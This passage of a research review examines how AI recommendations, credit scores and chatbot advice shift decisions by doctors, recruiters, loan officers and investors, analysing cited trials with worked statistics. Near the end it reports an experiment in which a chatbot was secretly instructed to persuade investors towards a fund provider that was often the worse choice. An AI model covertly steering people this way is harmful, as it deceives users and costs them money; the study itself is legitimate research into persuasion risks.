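Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that the result resembles the known effect of any inaccurate information. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also make a worse decision, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial cannot rule out this explanation because all the wrong advice came from an AI.

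To answer it, researchers would need a control group that received the same wrong diagnoses, word for word, from what they believed was a human colleague. They would also need a group that received sound advice from a colleague. The effect specific to automation would then be

(score with sound AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with sound human advice − score with wrong human advice)

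Suppose physicians scored 85% with correct AI advice and 71% with wrong AI advice, and 84% and 72% with correct and wrong advice from a colleague. The gap between correct and wrong advice would be 14 points for the AI and 12 for the colleague, so only two points would be due to the source being an AI. A group given no advice would show how much of each gap came from wrong advice lowering scores and how much from correct advice raising them.

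An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), used a similar design. Physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, some of which the researchers labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the diagnoses worse whichever label it had. This supports the objection, but the experiment used only eight cases, its sample was skewed towards less experienced physicians, and it took place before doctors had language models that could argue at length for a diagnosis.

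Even if the objection is right, the effect still matters, though it may need a different name. An AI tool can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the people who ask. The objection does affect the choice of remedy, because warning doctors specifically about AI would help little if they accept wrong advice from any source. According to HealthManagement's *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* (2026), Rodman and Zwaan have also argued that biases do not automatically make a language model defective. They want researchers to ask whether a doctor and an AI together perform better than human reasoning alone, which a comparison of right advice with wrong advice cannot show.

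### When following the advice helps

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that US physicians often improved their answers after consulting GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient describing chest discomfort and answered four questions about what to do. After each answer, they consulted GPT-4 and could revise what they had written. For the first two questions they read a prepared response, and for the last two they could ask the model whatever they liked.

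The actor in the video was either a white man or a Black woman, assigned at random, and both followed the same script. This let the researchers check whether the AI's advice introduced or worsened demographic bias.

| Patient in the video | Correct before AI advice | Correct after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

After the advice, physicians answered an average of 0.72 more questions out of four correctly when the patient was the man and 0.70 more when the patient was the Black woman. They had scored higher for the woman before the advice, the reverse of the bias an earlier study found with the same videos, and the advice left that gap almost unchanged. But each group had only 25 physicians, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference in how they responded to advice.

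The check also covers only part of the problem. On the first two questions, every physician read the same prepared response from the model, so its advice could not differ between the two patients. Those questions could only show whether physicians accepted the advice more readily for one patient than for the other. Goh and colleagues separately queried the model with and without demographic details, and its suggestions stayed the same, but they tested only one case.

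Most of the improvement came from the first question, on how urgently to treat the patient. Only 12% of physicians initially gave the answer the researchers counted as correct, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test too. A physician who asked then might have had the wrong answer confirmed, without knowing that ChatGPT had given different advice a year earlier.

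The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) shows that clinicians sometimes change a diagnosis even when the AI agrees with it. In 1,300 assessments of ear images, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. The AI had agreed with the clinician's correct diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so at most 13 can have been lost by switching to the AI's answer.

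When the clinicians in that study disagreed with the AI, they accepted its diagnosis 79% of the time. Their final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's diagnosis and 32% of those where they rejected it. Accepting it more often would probably have improved their accuracy further.

Underreliance also limited the benefit in a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases using conventional resources, and half of the physicians could also use a language model. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model may have improved so little because they rejected its advice or did not know how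 to ask for it.

### Learning from patients who recover

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who follow a bad recommendation correct themselves when they see what happens to their patients. The 223 participants, who said they worked as doctors, each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients "highly sensitive" to an experimental drug and the other 30 "lowly sensitive". Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

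The labels did not predict which patients would recover. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient. Vinas and colleagues define the drug's true effectiveness as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

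| Measure | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the labels led physicians to withhold a useful drug. If they had treated the "lowly sensitive" patients as often as the others, about five more of the 30 would have recovered (30 × 0.34 × 0.50).

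The labels also shaped the evidence the physicians saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and 11 of the others, of whom about 8 recovered. Someone who judged the drug by the number of recoveries would think it worked twice as well in patients labelled "highly sensitive", although the recovery rate was about the same in both groups. A wrong recommendation can therefore produce experience that appears to confirm it.

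Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from contradictory evidence, but the evidence against a difference between the two labels was weaker than that suggests. In the first experiment, a typical physician could compare about 27 treated "highly sensitive" patients with 17 treated "lowly sensitive" ones. The standard error of the difference in recovery rates between these groups is about 14 percentage points, so a physician who initially trusted the AI somewhat could reasonably still expect a moderate difference after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference to the AI by doctors who know nothing about the disease.

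The belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend, but the AI may not have caused it. Ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. People make the same mistake without AI, and the experiments had no group that saw patients without labels. The AI's labels do explain the gap of about 20 points between ratings for patients who were alike.

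In the first experiment, physicians rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither their ratings nor their general attitude to AI predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions.

### Skill without the AI

An AI tool can also affect decisions that doctors make without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Among colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

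One explanation is that doctors got used to waiting for the AI's highlights and searched less carefully without them. This is plausible because participants in Vicente and Matute's laboratory experiments kept making an AI's errors after they stopped using it. But nobody randomly assigned the Polish doctors to use AI. The age or risk of the patients who had colonoscopies without it, the doctors' workload, or the reasons for not using the tool may also have changed. Any of these changes could have lowered the detection rate, so the study is a serious warning but only moderate evidence that AI caused a loss of skill.

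A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months, then have both groups work unaided on similar patients. If the group that had used the AI found fewer adenomas, the AI would be the likely cause. Continuing the comparison for some months would also show whether the skill returned. A temporary decline would call for refresher practice, while a permanent one would call for a different way of using the tool.

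If the effect is real, even a rule requiring doctors to declare every use of AI would not reveal it, because the record of an affected colonoscopy would correctly state that the doctor worked without AI.

### Whether clinicians notice

None of these medical studies directly tested whether clinicians notice an AI's influence. That would mean estimating how much the AI changed each person's decisions and comparing the estimate with the person's own account. Some studies measured confidence, which gives a hint. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. When the advice was wrong, their diagnostic accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, but their confidence rose by 5.7 points. They had little reason to suspect that the AI had misled them, and might have been less inclined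 to ask a colleague.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports radiology residents' own reasons for changing their assessments. Their reasons for changing a mammogram's rating were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. So doctors can notice an influence and will report it, at least in a study. But their accounts may be inaccurate, as people's were in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, and asking why an assessment changed does not identify doctors who stopped searching because the AI had found nothing.

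*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether researchers could distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. They did barely better than chance. They call this "compelling evidence" that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is some evidence against wholesale copying, and a reminder that laboratory effects may not carry over to a clinic. But notes can look alike on average even if the tool changed many individual decisions.

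*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025) compared the radiation doses that doctors chose for patients with lung or liver cancer, first alone and then with AI. Most statistical comparisons found no significant difference between the two sets of doses, yet the doctors had changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer. If doctors raise some doses and lower others, the average may barely move even though many patients receive a different treatment. Some of these changes may have come from a second look at the case rather than from the AI.

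### What happens to patients

A changed diagnosis harms a patient only if it leads to worse treatment. This happened in an older study, cited in *Black Box Warning* (2023), of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners, both of which carry risks.

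Recent experiments usually measure the decision but not its effect on patients. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and said whether they would order a CT scan. After an AI alert, they said they would order one for about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had initially missed. That seems likely to help patients, but the researchers did not track admissions, length of treatment or deaths. They also included only cases that the AI had read correctly, so the study cannot show what effect the AI's errors would have.

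Studies of patient outcomes are difficult partly because they need so many patients. Suppose a tool's wrong advice changes one in 50 decisions, and one in ten of those changes causes a serious complication. The complication rate would then rise by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 2% to 2.2%. Researchers would need about 80,600 patients in each group to detect that rise with 80% power.

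## How far do AI recommendations shift hiring decisions?

Employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it is hard to tell whether they were wrong to follow an AI's recommendation. Experiments on hiring therefore often use applicants who are equally qualified, or whose real occupation the researchers know, and test whether AI recommendations change who gets picked.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys showing that the share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Most employers seem to keep a person involved. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

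### What a recruiter can check

AI enters hiring at several points, and some of its outputs are easier to check than others.

| AI output | What the recruiter can check | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of a CV database | The CVs near the top | Good candidates further down |
| Pass or fail label | The CV behind the label | Wrongly failed candidates, if nobody opens their CVs |
| Summary of an application | The original documents | Anything the summary leaves out |
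| Interview score | The recording or transcript, if there is one | How the tool turned the answers into a score |

Recruiters have little time for such checks. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study of software hiring that found recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where an AI interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes, so watching one recording takes as long as reading about 60 to 80 résumés at that pace. The platform's reports link to the recording and transcript, but recruiters mostly don't open them.

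### Recommendations with a racial bias

Wilson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, tested whether people correct a biased AI when they can read the résumés themselves. They recruited 528 people online in the US to choose candidates for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview. Two of the men were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships in student or cultural associations indicated each candidate's race.

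Participants first chose without AI. They then saw, in random order, three sets of simulated recommendations, shown as green ticks and red crosses. The neutral set recommended one white and one non-white candidate. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderately biased set, the researchers either copied or reversed the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates when ranking similar résumés.

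Participants who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured the white candidates and how often participants picked both (estimates from the researchers' statistical model).

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
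|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Reversing the severe bias changed participants' choices by 81 percentage points for high-status jobs and 71 points for low-status ones. Anthropic's trial with data analysts found a similar shift of 72 points. The results may be similar because the options were defensible in both studies. When four candidates are equally good, the AI's recommendation is a convenient tiebreaker, and following it doesn't lead to a worse hire. The harm from such a bias appears only over many decisions.

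The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so the researchers did not test whether people would follow a biased AI when it recommended a clearly weaker candidate.

### Did participants notice the bias?

Participants matched the moderately biased AI almost exactly but were somewhat less biased than the severely biased one. According to the University of Washington's account of the study, this suggests that people may recognise obvious bias without fully counteracting it. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said, "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

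There is a simpler explanation for the difference. Suppose that participants go against the AI in 10% of scenarios, for reasons that have nothing to do with race. If the AI always favours white candidates, participants will favour them 90% of the time. If it favours them 73.7% of the time, departures in the two directions partly cancel, and participants will favour them in

(0.737 × 0.9) + (0.263 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

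of scenarios. The same independence opens a gap of ten points in one case and five in the other. The experiment could not reliably detect a gap of five points. Even the 24-point difference between neutral recommendations and a moderate bias towards non-white candidates, for high-status jobs, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants also had little chance to discover the bias. Each saw only one severely biased scenario, and an unbiased AI that picked two of four equal candidates at random would choose two from the same group a third of the time. A recruiter who handles hundreds of applications would see more evidence but could still miss a moderate bias, for the statistical reasons explained earlier.

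Wilson and Caliskan later wrote in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025) that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" the biases that enter their decisions. The experiment supports the claim about mitigation but provides no direct evidence about identification, because the researchers never asked participants whether they had noticed a bias. Participants could see the ticks and may have followed them knowingly, without realising that the ticks depended on race.

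Participants' ratings of the AI afterwards were a poor guide to its influence. Among people who called the recommendations poor, a severe bias towards non-white candidates in high-status jobs still lowered the chance that they chose mostly white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched the stereotype (white people in high-status jobs, others in low-status ones), but by 49 points when it contradicted the stereotype.

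Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resisted the stereotypical bias because it was easier to spot. Some people may instead have ignored the AI for other reasons and then truthfully called it unimportant. That would not explain the 49-point shift, which is the experiment's best hint of an influence that people failed to recognise or report. But this analysis was exploratory and divided participants into small groups, so researchers need to repeat it and ask participants directly what they noticed.

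### Taking an implicit association test first

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and half took it afterwards. The test measures unconscious associations by timing how fast people sort words and pictures into categories. This version paired race with status. Employers use similar tests in bias training.

In the paper, people who took the test first were about 13 points more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13 points less likely to choose Asian candidates for low-status ones. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. This result is narrower than the University of Washington's statement that "bias dropped 13%" when the test came first.

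The result also does not show that the test made people less dependent on the AI, because it is an average over all the scenarios, including those without AI and those where the AI already favoured non-white candidates. Wilson and colleagues report no significant evidence that task order changed the effect of the recommendations. The test may have made people think about stereotypes and try to correct for them, which would counter an AI bias that follows a stereotype but worsen one that goes against it. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from being reminded of stereotypes.

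### When a tool reduces bias

An earlier experiment suggests that people do not always adopt a tool's bias. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed online workers eight real professional biographies, with names and job titles removed, to create the Hybrid Hiring dataset. The workers had to pick the four from a given occupation, such as surgeon, while the other four came from a similar one, such as physician. Each group had equal numbers of men and women.

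Some workers had no help, while others saw recommendations from a deep neural network, from a simpler "bag of words" model based only on which words occur, or from a program that chose at random. The interface was the same each time. Peng and colleagues measured bias as the share of qualified women picked minus the share of qualified men picked. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the three occupations where it was statistically significant (marked with an asterisk) in at least one group of workers.

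| Occupation | No AI | Neural network | Bag of words | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9* | +3 | +15* | +7 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −3 | −16* | −13* |
| Teacher | +10* | +2 | +7 | +3 |

The bag-of-words model favoured female paralegals by 23 points and male surgeons by 16, and workers who used it favoured the same genders in those occupations. Workers who used the neural network showed no significant bias in any occupation, although the network favoured female paralegals by 11 points.

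The evidence that the network reduced bias is weaker than the evidence that the other model passed it on. Random recommendations had no significant bias, yet they shrank the gap for teachers almost as much as the network did and widened the gap for surgeons to 13 points, so changes of several points may be due to chance.

The two models differed more clearly in how often people accepted their mistakes. Workers accepted 70% to 81% of the bag-of-words model's wrong recommendations, depending on the occupation, and 50% to 66% of the network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand, but they did not test this. The bag-of-words model's users were also more accurate, picking 66% to 75% of the right candidates, compared with 61% to 70% for the network's users and 52% to 61% for people alone. An employer comparing the two tools on accuracy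 would therefore have chosen the bag-of-words model, even though it passed on more bias.

As with the radiation doses, random recommendations changed many individual decisions but barely changed average accuracy. For attorneys, workers identified 60% of the right candidates alone and 57% with random recommendations. But they accepted 62% of the wrong recommendations, so they judged only 38% of those candidates correctly. To reach 57% overall, they must have judged about 76% correctly when the recommendation was right.

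### Recruiters with real vacancies

Neither experiment involved a real job. Peng and colleagues collected their data in 2019, with models much simpler than today's. Most of Wilson and colleagues' participants had little or no hiring experience, and they picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original scenarios, which the researchers discarded. But they had almost a minute per résumé, more than the software recruiters took, and no further applications waiting. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, says it is "almost impossible" to get access to real hiring data.

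Some field experiments have produced results more favourable to AI. Aka and colleagues advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly divided the applicants between recruiters who saw the AI's report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score. The recruiters chose 140 finalists, and 108 of them turned up for an interview with a hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had chosen them. When no-shows are counted as failures, 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of the others.

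The report changed who reached the final. About 48% of the finalists chosen with it had at least a mid-level AI rating on every skill, compared with 23% of those chosen without it. The finalists chosen with the report had lower résumé scores, but more of them passed a blind interview, so its influence seems largely justified, even though the recruiters seldom checked the transcripts. An outside expert who reviewed 60 interviews agreed with the AI in 96% of cases on whether a candidate had shown any skill at all.

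The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 34 points. Each recruiter worked either with the report or without it throughout, so some of the difference may reflect better recruiters in the group that had the report. Two authors work for the company that sells the tool. Passing an interview also doesn't show that a candidate will do the job well.

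A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one job, shows how recruiters can come to treat a recommendation as a rule. They could shortlist anyone, but they concentrated on the 287 people whom the tool had labelled as passing. They did not consider the 19,133 who had been invited to the AI interview but had not completed it, so any strong candidates in that group were lost without anyone deciding to reject them. The finalists still passed more often than those from the ordinary process, by 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

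AI can also affect hiring by gathering evidence that recruiters use. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the decisions. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), recruiters gave higher scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, but relied more on a standardised test when deciding whom to hire.

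### Fairer shortlists

The best field data on recruiters who see an AI ranking come from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates there. Recruiters could view or skip a list of 100 AI-recommended candidates before searching the CV database. The system hid names, photographs and gender. The researchers measured gender balance by dividing the rate at which recruiters contacted available women by the rate for available men, so 1 means parity.

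If recruiters had simply contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when they skipped the list and 0.85 when they looked at it and then searched. In the latter case, it was 0.79 for candidates taken from the list and 0.88 for those found afterwards. Recruiters therefore chose selectively from the list, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing it improved their later searches.

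The kind of job may explain the improvement instead. Recruiters chose when to use the list, and the ratio covers all available CVs rather than only qualified candidates, so a search for electricians will favour men. The AI's own lists had a ratio of 0.659 for jobs where recruiters looked at the list and 0.642 for all jobs, which implies about 0.61 for the jobs where they skipped it. That difference of roughly 0.05 existed before any recruiter had chosen a candidate, and it is as large as the 0.04 improvement credited to combining human and AI.

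Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews separately. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI's scores than in those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting applicants' success in the labour market a year later. Part of that accuracy could be circular, because most of the largest US companies use the tool, and some may have hired the applicants because of similar scores.

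The recruiters in that study did not see the AI's scores, so the study cannot show how far they would have followed them. Overruling a good tool does seem to lead to worse hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of 15 service firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to job test results had worse hires on average. The managers were not randomly assigned, so those who made more exceptions may also have had harder posts to fill.

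But recruiters may also check a tool less when it is better, as the earlier arithmetic on the effort of checking suggests. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. According to Kaya and Bogers, experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI.

Few of these studies tracked the people hired after they started work. Jabarian and Henkel reported both retention and productivity, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, but their AI only conducted the interviews, and recruiters evaluated the candidates. In *AI Integration in Hiring*, Ali (2026) has registered a randomised trial that will measure the job performance of employees whose CVs an AI helped to evaluate.

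## How far do scores and AI advice shift lending and investment decisions?

Lenders learn more about their mistakes than employers do, because they can see whether a borrower repays. But they see this only for loans they grant, so a lender who wrongly rejects someone because of a low score will probably never know. People who choose their own investments bear the loss from bad advice, though they may mistake it for an ordinary poor return.

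### How a score reaches a loan officer

A credit score condenses information about an applicant into a number that indicates the risk of default. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes how BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small firms, introduced scores to its staff. A loan officer visits the business to gather information, for example by multiplying the number of tables a restaurant serves at lunch by the price of a meal to estimate sales. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then reviews the file. They can approve or reject the loan, change its size or length, ask for more information, or refer the case to a regional manager. The bank's model calculated the score from the same file, including the officer's impression of how well organised the business was, so the score contained no new facts about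 the applicant.

Some lenders set a cut-off score, which works as a nudge. Suppose an officer needs only one click to approve an applicant with a score of 600 but must write a justification to approve one with 599. The two applicants are almost equally likely to repay, and the officer is free to approve both. But approving the second takes more work and exposes the officer to blame if the loan fails, so fewer people with 599 will get loans. If officers almost never override the cut-off, the score effectively determines who gets a loan. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this situation in its judgment on the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

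Some indirect evidence suggests that people decide differently near a cut-off. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than human underwriters' loans. The gap was larger at thresholds where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. However, the experiment did not compare underwriters' decisions with and without cut-offs, so it does not show how many decisions the cut-offs changed.

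### Committees that had not yet seen the score

Paravisini and Schoar tested BancaMia's scores for four months in eight branches. As the committee began discussing each application, a research assistant randomly assigned it to one of three groups. In the first group, the committee saw no score, and in the second it saw the score from the start. In the third, it made a provisional decision knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards, and could then revise that decision.

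Without scores, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications and referred or postponed the rest. Scores raised that share by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the number of undecided cases by about 42%. Committees also took longer with scores rather than using them as a shortcut. They spent about 45 seconds more on each application, up from an average of 4.7 minutes, and most of the extra time went to harder cases.

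Much of this effect occurred before the committees saw the score. At the provisional stage, the share of applications decided in the third group was 3.9 points higher than without scores, and it was 5.2 points higher once the score had appeared. Committees almost never reversed a provisional decision. The estimates are imprecise, but anchoring on the score cannot explain any increase at the provisional stage, because the committees had not yet seen it. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting a score gave people an incentive to use information they already had. They could not establish why. Committee members may have felt safer making a decision that a score could later justify, or may have wanted to look competent in front of their colleagues.

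This is a problem for studies that compare judgements before and after advice, because they assume the AI has not influenced the first answer. Here, this comparison would have measured only about a quarter of the effect (1.3 of 5.2 points). The bank's records would not help either, because they would correctly show that the committee had decided before seeing the score.

The effect also seems to have spread to applications without scores. In the first month, the share of applications that committees decided was 8 percentage points higher for those with scores than for those without, but by the third month the gap had disappeared. Paravisini and Schoar believe that committees had learned to infer the score from the file. The committees may instead have got into the habit of deciding more cases themselves, which would fit the finding that they did so even before seeing a score.

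The influence seems to have been mostly beneficial. In the randomised comparison, scores had no detectable effect on the number of loans issued, their size or the default rate, so the bank made similar loans using less of its managers' time. A separate comparison found fewer defaults and higher profits in branches that had scores than in similar branches without them. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not choose the branches with scores at random.

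### A recommended credit line as the default

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 firms that sell goods on credit. The firms used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. The average firm had over 7,000 customers, so staff could not look closely at each one. Most used the platform's report to document their approvals. Some had to follow its recommendation strictly, while others could depart from it slightly or with a senior manager's permission.

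In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the firms a slider for adjusting the recommended limit. It started at the model's recommendation, so anyone who did nothing accepted that figure. An email and a webinar encouraged staff to move it when they had information that the model lacked. The gap between the amounts lent and the model's recommendations grew 18% more in these firms than in the control group. Total lending did not detectably change, so staff mainly shifted credit between customers.

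Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among firms with the slider. The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model probably had the least information. Staff adjustments made no detectable difference for publicly listed companies or for private ones with accounts. Payment performance worsened among customers that many suppliers competed to serve. But firms with the slider also saw a 68% larger increase in orders, so they may have accepted more risk to win sales.

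The recommendation had probably been influencing credit for little-known companies more than it should have. However, people were also encouraged to use the slider, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the encouragement from that of the slider itself. The experiment was also short, the researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance, and Costello sits on the platform's advisory board. The slider always started at the model's recommendation, so the results cannot show how strongly the starting position influenced people. To measure that, researchers could start the slider slightly above the recommendation for some customers and slightly below it for others.

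The slider also made the model's influence harder to trace. Moving it changed the credit report, but the platform did not record the adjustment. Someone reading the report later would see a credit limit but could not tell how much of it came from the model and how much from a person.

### Do loan officers notice the influence?

There is very little direct evidence on whether lenders think scores affect their decisions. Paravisini and Schoar measured what committees did, not whether their members thought the score had affected them. Costello and colleagues surveyed lenders before introducing the slider, but asked how satisfied they were with the model, and the average rating was about 7 out of 10.

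Recent studies show when loan officers' judgement is useful, rather than how far AI advice shifts their decisions. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed small-business loans on which officers decided after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used "soft" information, such as a borrower's explanation for a lawsuit, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. An officer's comments on soft information can show what they added to the recommendation, but not how the recommendation affected the rest of their judgement.

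ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. This suggests that they had been accepting some recommendations too readily, but it does not show whether they had realised this.

Lay people, at least, seem to be poor judges of whether they are using a score well. In 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to predict whether loan applicants would default and whether criminal defendants, if released before trial, would miss their court date or be arrested again. They presented a risk score alongside the case in several ways, almost all of which made predictions more accurate.

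But participants could not reliably judge how accurate either the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also responded to the score in racially biased ways, even though the pretrial model's five inputs (age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and previous failures to appear in court) did not include race. Loan officers have more practice than online workers and may do better. But they never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so practice can teach them little about which rejections were wrong.

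### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Loan officers make many similar decisions about other people, and a manager can compare those decisions with those of other officers. Consumers choose for themselves, perhaps only once in several years, and usually nobody reviews the choice. Evidence about one group may therefore be of little use for understanding the other.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how an AI adviser affects consumers. Their online experiment at the University of Bayreuth had 2,300 participants in the role of investors. Each decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in every one of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same fictional index fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. If someone invests x units per period,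 the amount left after fees, before any growth, is

- provider A: 0.91 × (x − 2)
- provider B: 0.97 × (x − 6)

Provider A is better for investments of up to 66 units, and B is better for larger ones. For example, someone who invests 40 units keeps 34.6 with A and 33.0 with B, while someone who invests 100 keeps 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. Because both funds track the same index, the better provider for a given amount stays better however the market moves, so choosing the other counts as an error whatever the investor's attitude to risk.

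Some investors chose without advice. Others had to consult either a human adviser or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. For each investor, the researchers randomly picked a provider for the adviser to promote. They secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people towards it and offered human advisers a £2.50 bonus for each success.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one | Effect of reversing the promotion |
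|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 53 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 55 points |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31 points |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 44 points |

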